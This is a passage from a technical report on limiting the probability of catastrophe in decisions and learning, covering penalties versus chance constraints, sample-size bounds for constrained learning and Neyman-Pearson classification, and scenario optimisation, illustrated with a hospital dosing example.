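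A third round concerned whether a limit can be rewritten as an ordinary problem of maximising expected utility, in which free information never has negative value. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, derived the value of sample information in a Bayesian framework and extended the results to problems with limits. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming"*, countered that Jagannathan's utility function defined a different problem, so his results for it did not refute Blau. Jagannathan, in *Response* (1987), gave a counterexample to LaValle's claim that the utility function had to be linear in one of its arguments. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (Nau, 1987) then used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain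 the value of information in problems with limits.

LaValle seems to be right on the main point, whatever the merits of the dispute about linearity. Someone who maximises expected utility never pays to avoid a free forecast, because they could ignore it. But the builder who must meet the limit after each forecast would pay up to 4 to avoid one. No utility function can reproduce that behaviour, so using one to remove the anomaly means changing the rule.

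*Cost Risk Analysis* (Held, 2020) credits a better defence of limits to an anonymous reviewer, who suggested that one shouldn't ask for the value of information at all when the objective counts costs but leaves out benefits. In the flood example, the −4 is only the change in the builder's spending, and the extra money buys a bridge that never fails. Calling this a loss assumes that preventing failures below the limit is worth nothing. People who set limits need not believe that, even though a builder who follows the rule exactly will act as if it were true.

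### Who sets the number

People often favour limits because nobody can agree on K. Climate policy is an example. Held reports that analyses weighing the cost of cutting emissions against estimated damage have recommended almost every level of warming, from nearly what would happen without any policy to the lowest achievable. A temperature limit avoids the need to estimate the damage. Economists can work out the cheapest way of meeting it, and people can then judge whether the cost is acceptable. For a limit of 2°C, Held cites a cost of 0.06 percentage points of annual growth, which would otherwise be 1.6 to 3%.

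Ono and colleagues call the penalty on failure arbitrary and observe that stakeholders usually want an explicit constraint on the probability of failure, as in most space missions. Before NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct each trajectory by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, set at 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

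A limit also prevents better everyday performance from offsetting more deaths. Suppose K is 120, so the hospital uses C, and engineers then reduce A's ordinary risk from 0.10 to 0.05 without making it any safer. A's combined loss falls from 0.22 to 0.17, which is lower than C's 0.20, so the hospital switches to a model that kills 1 patient in 1,000. A penalty should do this if K is the right weight for a death, but the switch would surprise anyone who thought of K as a safety measure. With a limit of 0.0005, A remains infeasible however accurate it becomes.

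These arguments don't determine what the limit should be. *The Value of Information in a Risk Management Approach to Climate Change* frames the policy question as how much risk of catastrophe society is willing to accept, which is no easier to agree on than the size of a penalty. Bordley and Pollock cite a tutorial on the point that a decision-maker may have only a vague idea of the right limit, and they say that engineers commonly reuse one from past applications that went well. Disagreement about the penalty K can also lead to disagreement about the limit alpha. On the first curve in this section, someone who thinks a death is as bad as 100 units of ordinary loss would want a limit of 1 in 10,000, and someone who thinks it is as bad as 10,000 units would want 1 in 100,000.

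Climate economists have tried to combine the two rules by deriving the penalty from a limit. A limit alone caused problems because they expect to learn more about how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and if the response turns out to be very strong, past emissions may already have made the limit impossible to meet. Held describes a method that starts with an agreed target, such as a 66% chance of staying below 2°C, and sets the penalty for overshooting so that the best plan under present knowledge just meets the target. Planners then keep that penalty as knowledge improves. With this method, free information can no longer have a negative value, and a best plan exists even if the target cannot be met. Unlike K times p, this penalty grows with the size of the overshoot.

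The derived penalty is only as well founded as the target it comes from, but part of it can be checked against estimates of actual harm. According to the University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026), Avakumović and Blanz added explicit damage to agriculture, labour productivity and health to a model of this kind. That damage accounted for 58% of the risk implied by a 2°C target with a 65% chance of success. They also found that the target and its derived penalty led to nearly equivalent outcomes in an updated climate model.

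## What is guaranteed when the same data train the model and check the limit?

A hospital that chooses and checks a model on the same records can still guarantee a limit on deaths. The bounds so far assumed that it had finalised the model before seeing the test records. Without that assumption, it needs more records, because it must allow for every model it could have chosen. It is harder to guarantee that the chosen model also has nearly the lowest ordinary risk possible within the limit, because an unlucky sample can rule out the best model.

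Suppose each record shows the smallest dose that would have killed the patient. The hospital can then count the deaths that any model would have caused, including models it has never used. Real records contain much less, so the numbers below are optimistic.

### Why a clean record can mislead

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 candidate models, each of which kills 2 patients in 10,000, twice the limit. Each model has a 0.25% chance of causing no deaths on 30,000 records. If deaths under different models are independent, the chance that at least one model causes none is 92%. The hospital would choose that model, apply the zero-event bound, and announce with 95% confidence that it kills at most 1 patient in 10,000, when the true rate is 2 in 10,000.

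The zero-event bound is still correct for each model taken separately, but here the hospital applies it only to a model picked because it happened to have no events in the same data.

The repair is to allow for all the models at once. A model with p above alpha gets through n records without a death with probability at most (1 − alpha)^n, which is at most e^(−alpha × n). If there are M models, the chance that any infeasible one gets through is at most M times this, whether or not the models endanger the same patients. To keep that chance at or below delta, the hospital needs

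n ≥ ln(M/delta) / alpha

For a million models, a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a delta of 0.05, this comes to about 168,000 records. With 95% confidence, every model that causes no deaths on those records has a p of at most 1 in 10,000. This is a uniform bound, so the hospital can pick whichever of these models has the lowest ordinary loss. A million models require only 5.6 times as many records as one model, because the required number of records grows logarithmically with M. Another thousandfold increase in M would add 69,000 records.

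The list M has to include every model that the hospital could have ended up with, and the hospital has to fix the list before it sees the records. If engineers study the deaths and then design a new model to avoid them, the guarantee doesn't cover the new model unless it was already on the list.

A computer makes the list finite because it stores every number to limited precision. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, mention that rounding to machine precision turns an infinite class into a finite one, for which much tighter bounds are available. But a model with 1,000 adjustable numbers of 32 bits each still has 2^32,000 possible versions, and the formula then requires about 222 million records.

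The hospital can divide delta unequally among the models. Scott and Nowak take a sequence of increasingly rich classes and give the k-th class a share of delta proportional to 2^(−k). These shares add up to no more than delta, however long the sequence is. In the formula above, moving one class further along the sequence requires ln(2)/alpha, or about 7,000, extra records beyond those required by the larger class itself. The hospital can therefore use the data to choose how complicated the model should be.

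### Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem

Chamon and Ribeiro give a guarantee that also covers infinite classes. They start from PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", the standard account of when a finite sample is enough to find a nearly optimal model. They add a C for constraints. In this report's example, a class of models is PACC learnable if, for every epsilon and delta between 0 and 1, some number of cases is enough to find a model that with probability at least 1 − delta satisfies both

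ordinary risk ≤ P* + epsilon

p ≤ alpha + epsilon

Here P* is the lowest ordinary risk of any feasible model in the class. The required number of cases may depend on the class, epsilon and delta, but it must be large enough for every distribution of patients.

Their algorithm is constrained empirical risk minimisation. Among the models whose catastrophe frequency in the sample is at most alpha, it picks the one with the lowest average ordinary loss in the sample. Theorem 1 in their paper states that a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is PAC learnable, which requires a finite VC dimension d. It also states that the algorithm achieves both guarantees with

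n ≥ C × (d + ln(1/delta)) / epsilon²

cases, where C is an unspecified constant. Chamon and Ribeiro conclude that constrained learning is, in this sense, no harder than ordinary learning.

For the limit on deaths, the relevant d is the VC dimension of the catastrophe indicators, which equal "yes" for a death and "no" for a survival.

The proof begins with a uniform bound. Given enough cases, the sample average of a bounded loss is within epsilon of its true average for every model in the class. The loss must be bounded because a sample can easily miss a very rare case, which could account for most of the true average of an unbounded loss. The catastrophe indicator and the combined loss are both bounded. The number of cases needed for the combined loss still grows in proportion to K², as it did with Hoeffding's bound, but the formula omits this dependence.

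The chosen model's frequency of deaths in the sample is at most alpha, so its true frequency of deaths is at most alpha + epsilon.

For a rare event, epsilon matters more than alpha. With an epsilon of 0.01, which would be respectable for ordinary risk, a limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes a guarantee of at most 101 in 10,000. The hospital therefore needs an epsilon no larger than alpha. With both at 0.0001, d at 100 and delta at 0.05, the formula gives about 10 billion cases before multiplying by C, and the guarantee is still at most 2 deaths in 10,000, twice the limit. A preprint of Scott and Nowak (2004), *A Neyman-Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, gives a similar bound with explicit constants. With that bound, the hospital would need about 40 trillion cases to guarantee at most 2 deaths in 10,000.

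### A uniform bound for rare events

The theorem contains epsilon² because, like Hoeffding's bound for a single model, it does not account for how rare the event is. According to *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis noted that the unavoidable error shrinks much faster, like d/n instead of √(d/n), if some rule in the class makes no errors. Later bounds interpolate between these two cases.

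A relative-deviation bound makes the allowance for sampling error depend on how rare the event is. When the class is infinite, the bound also needs a replacement for M. On any set of records, many models' doses would kill exactly the same patients, so only the number of different patterns of deaths matters. Let S be the largest number of patterns that the class can produce on 2n records. We use 2n because the proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. If a model's doses are lethal exactly when one measurement exceeds a cutoff, then 2n records allow at most 2n + 1 patterns, one for each place the cutoff can fall. More generally, *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) shows that a class of VC dimension d can produce no more patterns than there are ways to choose d or fewer of the records. This number is at most (2en/d)^d, so ln(S) grows slowly with n.

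Let q be a model's catastrophe frequency in the sample. In its standard form, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − delta for every model in the class at once:

p ≤ q + 2√(q × A) + 4A, where A = (ln(S) + ln(4/delta)) / n

If a model causes no deaths in the sample, the bound is 4A, which shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n. Ignoring constants, getting it down to alpha takes

(d × ln(1/alpha) + ln(1/delta)) / alpha

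cases. In the example this is about 9 million, a thousandth of the 10 billion above. With the constants included, it is about 60 million.

A few deaths in the sample loosen the bound only a little. If the chosen model causes 600 deaths on 60 million records, its sample frequency is 1 in 100,000, and the bound on p rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.4 in 10,000. The relative-deviation inequality also needs fewer records than Theorem 1 when the sample contains deaths. If the hospital accepts any model with a sample frequency of at most 1 in 10,000, the inequality guarantees a true frequency of at most 2 in 10,000 with about 126 million records.

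The table compares these requirements for an alpha of 1 in 10,000 and a delta of 0.05.

| Models covered | Highest sample frequency accepted | Guaranteed limit on p | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 0 | alpha | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | alpha | 168,000 |
| VC dimension 100, relative deviation | 0 | alpha | 60 million |
| VC dimension 100, relative deviation | alpha | 2 × alpha | 126 million |
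| VC dimension 100, Scott and Nowak's constants | 1.5 × alpha | 2 × alpha | 40 trillion |

A VC dimension of 100 is also small by current standards. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* gives a formula in which the VC dimension of a fully connected neural network grows faster than its number of parameters. With a VC dimension of a million, the relative-deviation bound would need about 92 billion records without a death, before including constants. No hospital has that many, but 30,000 records that played no part in choosing the model would be enough for the first row.

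### A model exactly at the limit

The guarantee on deaths in Theorem 1 is sound. The guarantee on ordinary risk isn't, at least for the algorithm as stated.

Suppose a class contains only two models. The accurate model has an ordinary risk of 0 and kills exactly 1 patient in 10,000, which is the most the limit allows. The harmless model never kills anyone but has an ordinary risk of 1, the worst possible. The accurate model is feasible, so P* is 0.

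On a million records, the accurate model causes 100 deaths on average, and the algorithm accepts it only if it causes 100 or fewer. There is a 47% chance that it causes more, in which case the algorithm has to return the harmless model, whose ordinary risk exceeds P* by 1. More data doesn't help, because the number of deaths is still about as likely to fall above its average as below it. With 100 million records, the chance of rejecting the accurate model is 49.7%. The algorithm therefore fails to achieve the ordinary risk guaranteed by the theorem almost half the time, however large the sample, even though the theorem should apply, since the class has only two models and both losses lie between 0 and 1.

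The proof in Appendix A of Chamon and Ribeiro's paper doesn't cover this case. Chamon and Ribeiro write that near-optimality follows "immediately" from the uniform bound and the boundedness of the ordinary loss. This is true in learning without a constraint, where the algorithm picks the model with the lowest sample loss. The truly best model can't have a lower sample loss, and sample averages are close to true averages, so the chosen model must be nearly as good. With a constraint, this comparison works only if the truly best model also meets the limit on the sample. The appendix doesn't prove this, and in the example the truly best model often fails to meet the limit.

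The problem is less severe if the accurate model is slightly safer and causes 0.99 deaths per 10,000 patients. The algorithm still rejects it 43% of the time with a million records, but less than 0.1% of the time with a billion. For any model strictly inside the limit, a large enough sample makes rejection unlikely. However, the sample size needed depends on how close the model is to the limit, which the hospital doesn't know, and the PACC definition requires one sample size that works for every distribution.

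*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) makes a related criticism of guarantees for methods that train with multipliers. These guarantees assume that some model satisfies the constraints with a margin, and the size of the margin affects how much data the methods need. Rahimi and colleagues argue that the guarantees therefore depend on the distribution, even when they are stated as if they didn't. They prefer a definition in which the required sample size may vary with the distribution. That would solve the problem for the model at 0.99 in 10,000, but not for the one exactly at the limit, which the algorithm keeps rejecting at every sample size. Having a model with a margin doesn't help either, because the harmless model already has the largest margin possible.

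### Relaxing the sample limit or tightening the comparison

One way to repair the proof is to relax the limit on the sample. Suppose the hospital has enough records for every model's sample frequency to be within epsilon/2 of its true frequency, and accepts models with sample frequencies up to alpha + epsilon/2. Every feasible model now passes, including one exactly at the limit, so the comparison in the proof is valid again. Any model that passes has a true frequency of at most alpha + epsilon, as the PACC definition requires. PAC and PACC learnability are therefore still equivalent, and only the claim about the unrelaxed algorithm fails.

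A hospital that takes its limit seriously may not want this repair, because it could end up with a model that causes deaths at a rate above alpha. Leaving the sample limit at alpha has the same drawback. If engineers loosen a finely adjustable caution setting until the sample frequency equals alpha, the true frequency will exceed alpha about half the time.

The hospital can instead set the sample limit at alpha − epsilon/2. Every model that passes then has a true frequency of at most alpha. Models with true frequencies between alpha − epsilon and alpha may or may not pass, so the hospital can guarantee only that its ordinary risk will be close to the best available under a limit of alpha − epsilon. In the two-model example, this guarantee holds but is worthless, because it ensures only that the hospital does about as well as it would with the harmless model.

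The two repairs use the same algorithm, because a hospital that relaxes the sample limit around a target of alpha − epsilon does the same thing as one that tightens the sample limit below alpha. The repairs differ in whether the uncertainty leads to extra deaths or extra ordinary loss.

For rare events the hospital should again use a relative bound. The chance that a model's sample frequency is no more than half its true frequency p is at most e^(−n × p/8). If the hospital accepts models with sample frequencies up to alpha/2, it can guarantee that all those it accepts have true frequencies of at most alpha when

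n ≥ 8 × ln(M/delta) / alpha

For a million models this is about 1.3 million records, on which a model may cause up to 67 deaths. A particular model that kills 4 patients in 100,000 would pass about 96% of the time. The hospital can therefore expect to do about as well as the best model at that frequency. Hoeffding's bound, applied to all million models, puts the gap in ordinary risk at no more than about 0.004. (Each of these statements has its own confidence error, and the errors add up.)

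The increase in the hospital's ordinary risk depends on the trade-off curve. On the first curve in the previous section, the ordinary risk rises from 0.11 at a limit of 1 in 10,000 to 0.125 at a limit of 4 in 100,000. The hospital could avoid some of this increase by setting the sample limit at 90% of alpha instead of 50%, but it would then need about 34 million records.

### The same choice in Neyman-Pearson classification

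Researchers who extended Neyman and Pearson's 1933 scheme to unknown distributions had to make this choice too. According to Scott and Nowak, Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel apparently gave the first theoretical analysis in 2002. They relaxed the sample limit, minimising the sample miss rate subject to a sample false-alarm rate of at most alpha + epsilon/2. Their central lemma is the argument for the first repair: if all the sample rates are close enough to the true ones, the classifier's true false-alarm rate is at most alpha + epsilon, and its miss rate is close to the lowest possible with a false-alarm rate of at most alpha.

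Cannon and colleagues kept the slack at a fixed size. Scott and Nowak obtained substantially tighter bounds by making it shrink as the sample from the constrained class grows. Only cases from that class count, so if the hospital sets a limit for patients with an allergy that 1 patient in 100 has, it needs records from about 3 million patients to get 30,000 useful ones.

Scott and Nowak also show how to limit the false-alarm rate on average over all the samples the learner might have drawn, instead of with high probability. This average includes the unlucky samples, in which the bound fails and the true rate could be as high as 1. With a delta of 0.05, the hospital could guarantee only that the catastrophe frequency averages at most about 5%, however small alpha is. Setting delta to 0.0001, the same as alpha, lowers this limit to 2 in 10,000, provided that the hospital uses no model when none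 has a clean record. For a million models, this raises the requirement only from 168,000 records to about 230,000.

In 2011, Rigollet and Tong set a stricter requirement, that the true error rate be at or below alpha with high probability. They found that when both losses simply count errors, tightening the sample limit to meet this requirement leaves an excess miss rate for some distributions that never disappears, however much data the learner has.

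The two-model example shows why. Suppose a method keeps p at or below alpha with 95% confidence for every distribution. If the accurate model's death rate were slightly above alpha, the method would have to reject it at least 95% of the time. A tiny change in the death rate hardly alters the probability of any sample of a given size, so the method must also reject the accurate model at least 95% of the time when its death rate is exactly alpha. A strict guarantee therefore raises the probability of losing the best model from one half to at least 95%. This applies to every method that must return one of the two models, not only to those that set a limit on the sample.

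Rigollet and Tong avoided the problem by replacing the error counts with a convex surrogate and letting the learner blend classifiers from a finite collection. Randomising between the two dosing models has a similar effect. Suppose the accurate model causes 100 deaths on a million records. The binomial bound then limits its true frequency to about 1.18 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If the hospital uses the accurate model for about 85% of patients, chosen at random, and the harmless one for the rest, the overall frequency is at most 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence. The ordinary risk is about 0.15. With 10,000 deaths on 100 million records, it would be only 0.016. The ordinary risk added by a strict guarantee shrinks as data accumulate, because there is always a slightly safer option with only slightly higher ordinary risk. But the hospital would be choosing at random which patients get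 the more dangerous model, and people could object to that.

Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, first assume that the distribution of the constrained class is known. The learner can then identify the feasible classifiers exactly, so it never rejects the best one by accident and faces only the ordinary problem of choosing among them. They show that for most classes of classifiers, the worst-case excess error shrinks like √(d/n), up to logarithms, where n counts only cases from the class whose error the learner is minimising. They also prove that no method can do better, and believe this is the first such lower bound in this setting.

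There are exceptions. Suppose a test flags patients whose score is above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff always finds more of the sick and raises more false alarms, so the best cutoff is the lowest one the false-alarm limit allows. The learner can find it without data from any sick patients. If the limit allows every cutoff above some value but not that value itself, there is no lowest allowed cutoff, but the excess error still shrinks like d/n.

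The slower rate applies whenever a class contains two classifiers that each flag a case the other misses, and some third case that neither flags. Every class with a VC dimension of 3 or more contains such a pair. To choose between them, the learner must estimate which one catches more sick patients, and the error in that estimate shrinks only like 1/√n.

When the learner must also estimate the false-alarm rate, Kalan and Kpotufe let that rate exceed alpha by a small slack but still compare the learned classifier with the best one whose rate is at most alpha. The convergence rates are much the same as when the false-alarm rate is known, but the theorem requires the slack to be at most alpha/d, where d is the VC dimension. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a VC dimension of 100, the slack can be at most one in a million. By their estimate of the sample size, which grows with the inverse square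 of the slack, this would require hundreds of trillions of cases from the constrained class.

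## What if the model must avoid every catastrophe in the sample?

The hospital can consider only models that cause no deaths in the sample and pick the one with the lowest ordinary risk. If this problem is convex, the hospital needs far fewer records than the general bounds for infinite classes require. To reduce the number much further, it has to assume something about how quickly patients become rarer as they get more extreme.

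In the scenario approach, the hospital draws N cases at random. It then chooses the model with the lowest ordinary risk among those that are safe on all N cases.

### Why only a few records matter

Suppose first that every patient gets the same dose, and the hospital wants the highest dose that would have killed nobody in the sample. The patient with the lowest lethal dose determines that dose, and the hospital could delete every other record without changing it. A new patient dies only if they are more sensitive than all N patients in the sample. Each of the N + 1 patients is equally likely to be the most sensitive, so the chance of this is 1/(N + 1).

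Now suppose that the dose is a weighted sum of d measurements, such as body weight and age, and that the hospital chooses the d coefficients. Each record rules out the coefficients that would have killed that patient, which cuts away part of the space of possible choices along a flat boundary. The remaining region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed choices is also allowed. At most d of the records are enough to determine the best choice in that region.

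The rest of the argument is the same as before. If a new patient would die under the chosen model, adding that patient's record would change the solution, so that record would be one of the determining records. At most d of the N + 1 records are determining, so the chosen model's death rate, averaged over all the samples the hospital might have drawn, is at most d/(N + 1).

The argument requires an ordinary objective that doesn't depend on the N records. The hospital can estimate ordinary risk from a separate set of records. If it used the same records for both purposes, every record could affect the solution.

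### The bound for convex problems

A bound on the average still allows bad luck. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, bounded the probability that the chosen model breaks the limit:

Pr(p > alpha) ≤ the sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i) × alpha^i × (1 − alpha)^(N − i)

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i records from N. The right-hand side is the chance of seeing fewer than d events in N independent trials when an event has probability alpha in each trial. With d = 1 it is (1 − alpha)^N, the same as for a single model fixed in advance, so choosing one number from the data does not weaken the bound. For some convex problems the bound is exact.

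To keep the right-hand side at or below delta, it is enough that

N ≥ (2/alpha) × (ln(1/delta) + d)

An earlier bound, from Calafiore and Campi's *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006), has an extra logarithm. Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2020), in *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, give it as

N ≥ (2/alpha) × ln(1/delta) + 2d + (2d/alpha) × ln(2/alpha)

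The table compares the requirements for ten decision variables and a delta of one in a million.

| Bound | alpha = 0.001 | alpha = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Calafiore and Campi, 2006 | 180,000 | 318 million |
| Simple formula from the 2008 bound | 48,000 | 48 million |
| Binomial sum itself | 33,000 | 33 million |
| One model fixed in advance | 14,000 | 14 million |

The scenario approach also requires fewer records than the uniform bounds. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, a delta of 0.05 and 100 weights, the binomial sum requires about 1.2 million records. The death indicators of these models have VC dimension 100, for which the relative-deviation bound required 60 million. The scenario bound requires fewer partly because it covers only the model with the lowest ordinary risk, whereas a uniform bound covers every model with a clean record. If engineers pick a different clean model because it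 is easier to explain, the scenario bound no longer applies.

The method tends to be overcautious. With 48,000 records and ten weights, the average death rate is at most 2.1 in 10,000, about a fifth of the limit of 10 in 10,000. A single very sensitive patient can lower the dose for everyone, and if some patient in the sample would die under every available model, there is no solution. Choi and colleagues mention methods that discard some of the sampled requirements, which produce less conservative solutions but don't reduce the number of samples needed.

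### Without convexity

When the problem isn't convex, the number of adjustable quantities no longer limits the number of determining records. Suppose the hospital chooses only the time of a dose, as early as possible after admission, and each patient has a different one-hour window in which the drug would be lethal. If 24 of these windows cover the first day end to end, deleting any one of them would allow an earlier dose, so all 24 records determine the solution even though the hospital chooses only one number.

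The formula doesn't apply to neural networks either, because the set of weights that avoid a catastrophe for a given patient generally isn't convex. Even if it did apply, a network with a million weights would need about 20 billion records to limit the probability of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000.

The hospital can instead count the determining records after it has found the solution. Campi and Garatti did this for convex problems in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization* (2018), which judges a solution's risk from its observed complexity. A cruder version works without convexity. Suppose that rerunning the training method on only k of the N records would produce the same model. The other N − k records then act as a test of that model, and it passed without a death. Allowing for every possible choice of the k records, and for every possible k, gives with probability at least 1 − delta

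p ≤ (ln C(N, k) + ln(N/delta)) / (N − k)

With a million records, ten of them determining, and a delta of 0.05, p is at most 1.4 in 10,000. With 100 determining records, the bound rises to about 10 in 10,000. The hospital doesn't know how many determining records it will get, so it can't be sure in advance that it has collected enough data.

### Requiring safety everywhere

*Everywhere Learning* (June 2026), which sets alpha to zero, also requires a model that is safe on every sampled case, but compares it with the best model that is safe with probability one.

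No finite sample can establish that a model is safe for everyone. The paper uses the PACC definition of learnability with alpha set to zero, so the hospital asks for no catastrophes but is promised only that their frequency will be at most epsilon. The only other change is that the learned model's ordinary risk must be no more than epsilon below P*, as well as no more than epsilon above it, where P* is now the lowest ordinary risk of any model that is always safe.

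A target of zero removes the problem of a model exactly at the limit, because a model that never kills a patient always passes. The remaining difficulty is that the learned model can look better than P* if the patients it would kill are missing from the sample.

An example in the paper shows how slowly the gap between the loss and P* can close. A hospital must choose a single dose that does not exceed any patient's lethal dose x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared distance between the dose and 1. Some patients have an x arbitrarily close to 0, so only a dose of 0 is safe for everyone, and P* is 1. The hospital sets the dose to the smallest x in its sample. If x is spread evenly, a million records bring the loss to within about 0.000002 of P*. But if the share of patients with a lethal dose below x is about e^(−1/x) near zero, the smallest x in a million records is about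 0.07 and the loss is about 0.86, and a trillion records would only halve the gap.

In both cases a million records give a dose that kills about one patient in a million. The ordinary loss converges slowly, but the error favours the hospital because its dose works better than any dose that never kills. A hospital that sets a small positive limit on the probability of death need not regard this as a failure.

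To rule this out, the paper gives each case its own multiplier, which measures how much the requirement on that case raises the best achievable loss, relative to how likely the case is to appear in a sample. If no multiplier exceeds a number gamma, and sample averages converge to true averages throughout the class, convex problems with a strongly convex ordinary loss are learnable. The paper proves a weaker result for neural networks, whose ordinary risk may differ from P* by an additional amount that depends on how well the networks can approximate mixtures of one another. More data doesn't reduce this amount.

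The paper proposes capping the multipliers at gamma if they are too large. It shows that this amounts to relaxing the requirement on some cases, with a penalty of gamma for each unit of violation. The cap improves the statistical bound but brings back a penalty whose size someone must choose.

The experiment used FLORA-Bench, a benchmark for predicting whether a workflow of several cooperating AI agents will solve a coding task. The researchers trained a network to minimise its average prediction loss while keeping the loss on each case below a ceiling. They set the ceiling at a quantile of the losses from ordinary training, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The constrained network had fewer very high losses, but also fewer very low ones. On the source of coding problems with less training data, its loss was 8% lower and its accuracy 7.5% higher than with ordinary training.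 Capping the multipliers made the results vary less between seeds. The results are evidence that the method improves the worst predictions, but the experiment had no rare catastrophe, so it doesn't show how the method would handle one.

### Extrapolating from less extreme patients

With no further assumptions, showing that the probability of catastrophe is at most one in a million at this confidence requires at least 14 million cases without a catastrophe, even for a fixed model. Several methods need fewer because they assume a shape for the distribution of the most extreme cases (the tail).

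Suppose a drug works better at higher doses but kills a patient with sensitivity L if dose × L exceeds 1. The hospital has enough records to find the dose that kills 1 patient in 100, but its limit is 1 in 10,000. If sensitivities have an exponential tail, so that the share above r is e^(−r), halving that dose is enough. If they follow a power law, with a share of 1/r² above r, the hospital must divide the dose by ten. If the hospital assumes the exponential tail but the power law is correct, it will halve the dose and kill 1 patient in 400, which is 25 times its limit. It may not be able to detect the mistake from records of ordinary patients.

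Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart (2024), in *Optimization Under Rare Events*, study how the best decision changes as the limit on the probability of catastrophe approaches zero. They consider linear problems with several sources of risk, which may be correlated. For power-law tails, they derive a convex problem whose rescaled solution meets the limit and is optimal as the limit approaches zero. Setting up the convex problem requires the tail's rate of decay and the typical combinations of risks in extreme cases, but not a sample large enough to contain the catastrophe. They report no numerical experiments.

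The approximation for light tails, such as exponential or normal ones, is less reliable because it gets the scale of the best decision right but can exceed the limit. For example, if a patient takes three drugs and dies when the sum of three independent exponential risks is too large, the approximation allows about 53 deaths per 10,000 patients when the limit is 1. Reducing every dose by a fixed percentage keeps deaths within the limit once the limit is small enough, but it also reduces the benefit by the same percentage.

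The tail also affects how far the scenario dose falls below the best feasible dose. With a single dose, a limit of 1 in 10,000 and 30,000 records, the median scenario dose is 86% of the best under the exponential tail and 48% under the power law. Half of all power-law samples would give a dose between 31% and 68% of the best. This spread doesn't shrink as the limit tightens and the sample grows to match, because the largest value in a power-law sample stays unpredictable. Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart prove a general version of this result.

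They also state that with Calafiore and Campi's sample size, the scenario approach's share of the possible benefit eventually vanishes under both kinds of tail. This is right for power laws, although the cause is the extra logarithm that the 2008 bound removed. It seems wrong for light tails. Under the exponential tail, the dose depends on the logarithm of N, so the share approaches 100%.

Another common substitute for a chance constraint limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst alpha share of outcomes. According to the same paper, this hardly reduces the achievable benefit when tails are light and alpha is small, but halves it under a power law with exponent 2.

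### Sampling only the dangerous cases

Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart keep the scenario approach but draw cases only from the part of the distribution where a catastrophe could happen. They first rule out decisions that can't meet the limit alpha. They then find a group of cases that contains every catastrophe under any remaining decision and has probability at most M times alpha, for some fixed M. Within that group, the limit becomes alpha divided by the group's probability, and this ratio is at least 1/M. The number of sampled cases therefore stays below a fixed ceiling, however small alpha is.

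With the power law above and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the best dose is 0.01. Suppose the hospital has already established that the best dose is below 0.02. Only patients with a sensitivity above 50 could then die, and they make up 1 in 2,500 of the population. The limit within this group is 1 in 4, so 11 patients are enough for 95% confidence, compared with 30,000 from the whole population. But to find those 11, the hospital would have to screen about 27,500 people.

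The method therefore greatly reduces the computation needed for the optimisation, which has fewer requirements to satisfy, but it saves data only if a simulator can generate extreme cases directly. Without such a simulator, Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart suggest drawing ordinary cases and rejecting those outside the group, which takes a number of draws proportional to 1/alpha.

They assume that the risks jointly follow a power law, so that extreme cases look alike at every scale apart from their size, and that the problem scales in a regular way as the risks grow. One application is a rescue fund for insurers that owe one another money. The fund should be as small as possible while keeping the probability of any bankruptcy below a limit. With 15 decision variables, a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a delta of 1 in 100,000, their method uses 2,000 cases. They compare this with more than 200,000 under the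 2006 bound, but the 2008 bound would reduce that to about 53,000. For light tails, they credit Nemirovski and Shapiro with an earlier method that covers a narrower class of problems and whose sample size grows only like ln(1/alpha).

If the hospital misjudges the tail, it may leave some of the patients who could die out of the group, and the sample will never include them. The hospital may also get the group's size wrong. If the group is really 1 in 250 of the population, a death rate of 1 in 4 within it means 10 deaths per 10,000 patients, ten times the limit.

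### Testing at a higher dose

The decision-scaling method of Choi and colleagues uses ordinary samples but makes each requirement stricter. In the dosing example, every sampled patient must be able to survive a dose s times as large as the one the hospital will give. The required number of cases is

N ≥ (2 / alpha^(1/s^t)) × (ln(1/delta) + d)

where t describes how quickly the tail falls. It is 1 for an exponential tail and 2 for a normal one.

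Suppose the tail is exponential and 1.2 times the intended dose would kill 1 patient in 100,000. Reducing the dose to its intended level raises that probability to the power 1.2, which gives 1 in a million. The hospital therefore needs to test only for a frequency of 1 in 100,000, which takes a tenth as many cases as testing for 1 in a million. If the tail is normal, the power is 1.44, and with ten decision variables and a delta of 1 in a million, the number of cases needed for a limit of 1 in a million falls from 48 million to about 700,000.

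The proof requires the logarithm of the probability density to fall roughly like a power of distance, which excludes power-law tails. The requirement on each case must also scale regularly with the decision and the risks. Even then, for any small positive eta, the theorem guarantees a violation frequency of at most alpha^(1 − eta) only once alpha is small enough, and it gives no threshold. Choi and colleagues call the difference between this bound and alpha negligible in practice. But with eta at 0.1 and alpha at one in a million, the bound would permit a frequency about four times alpha.

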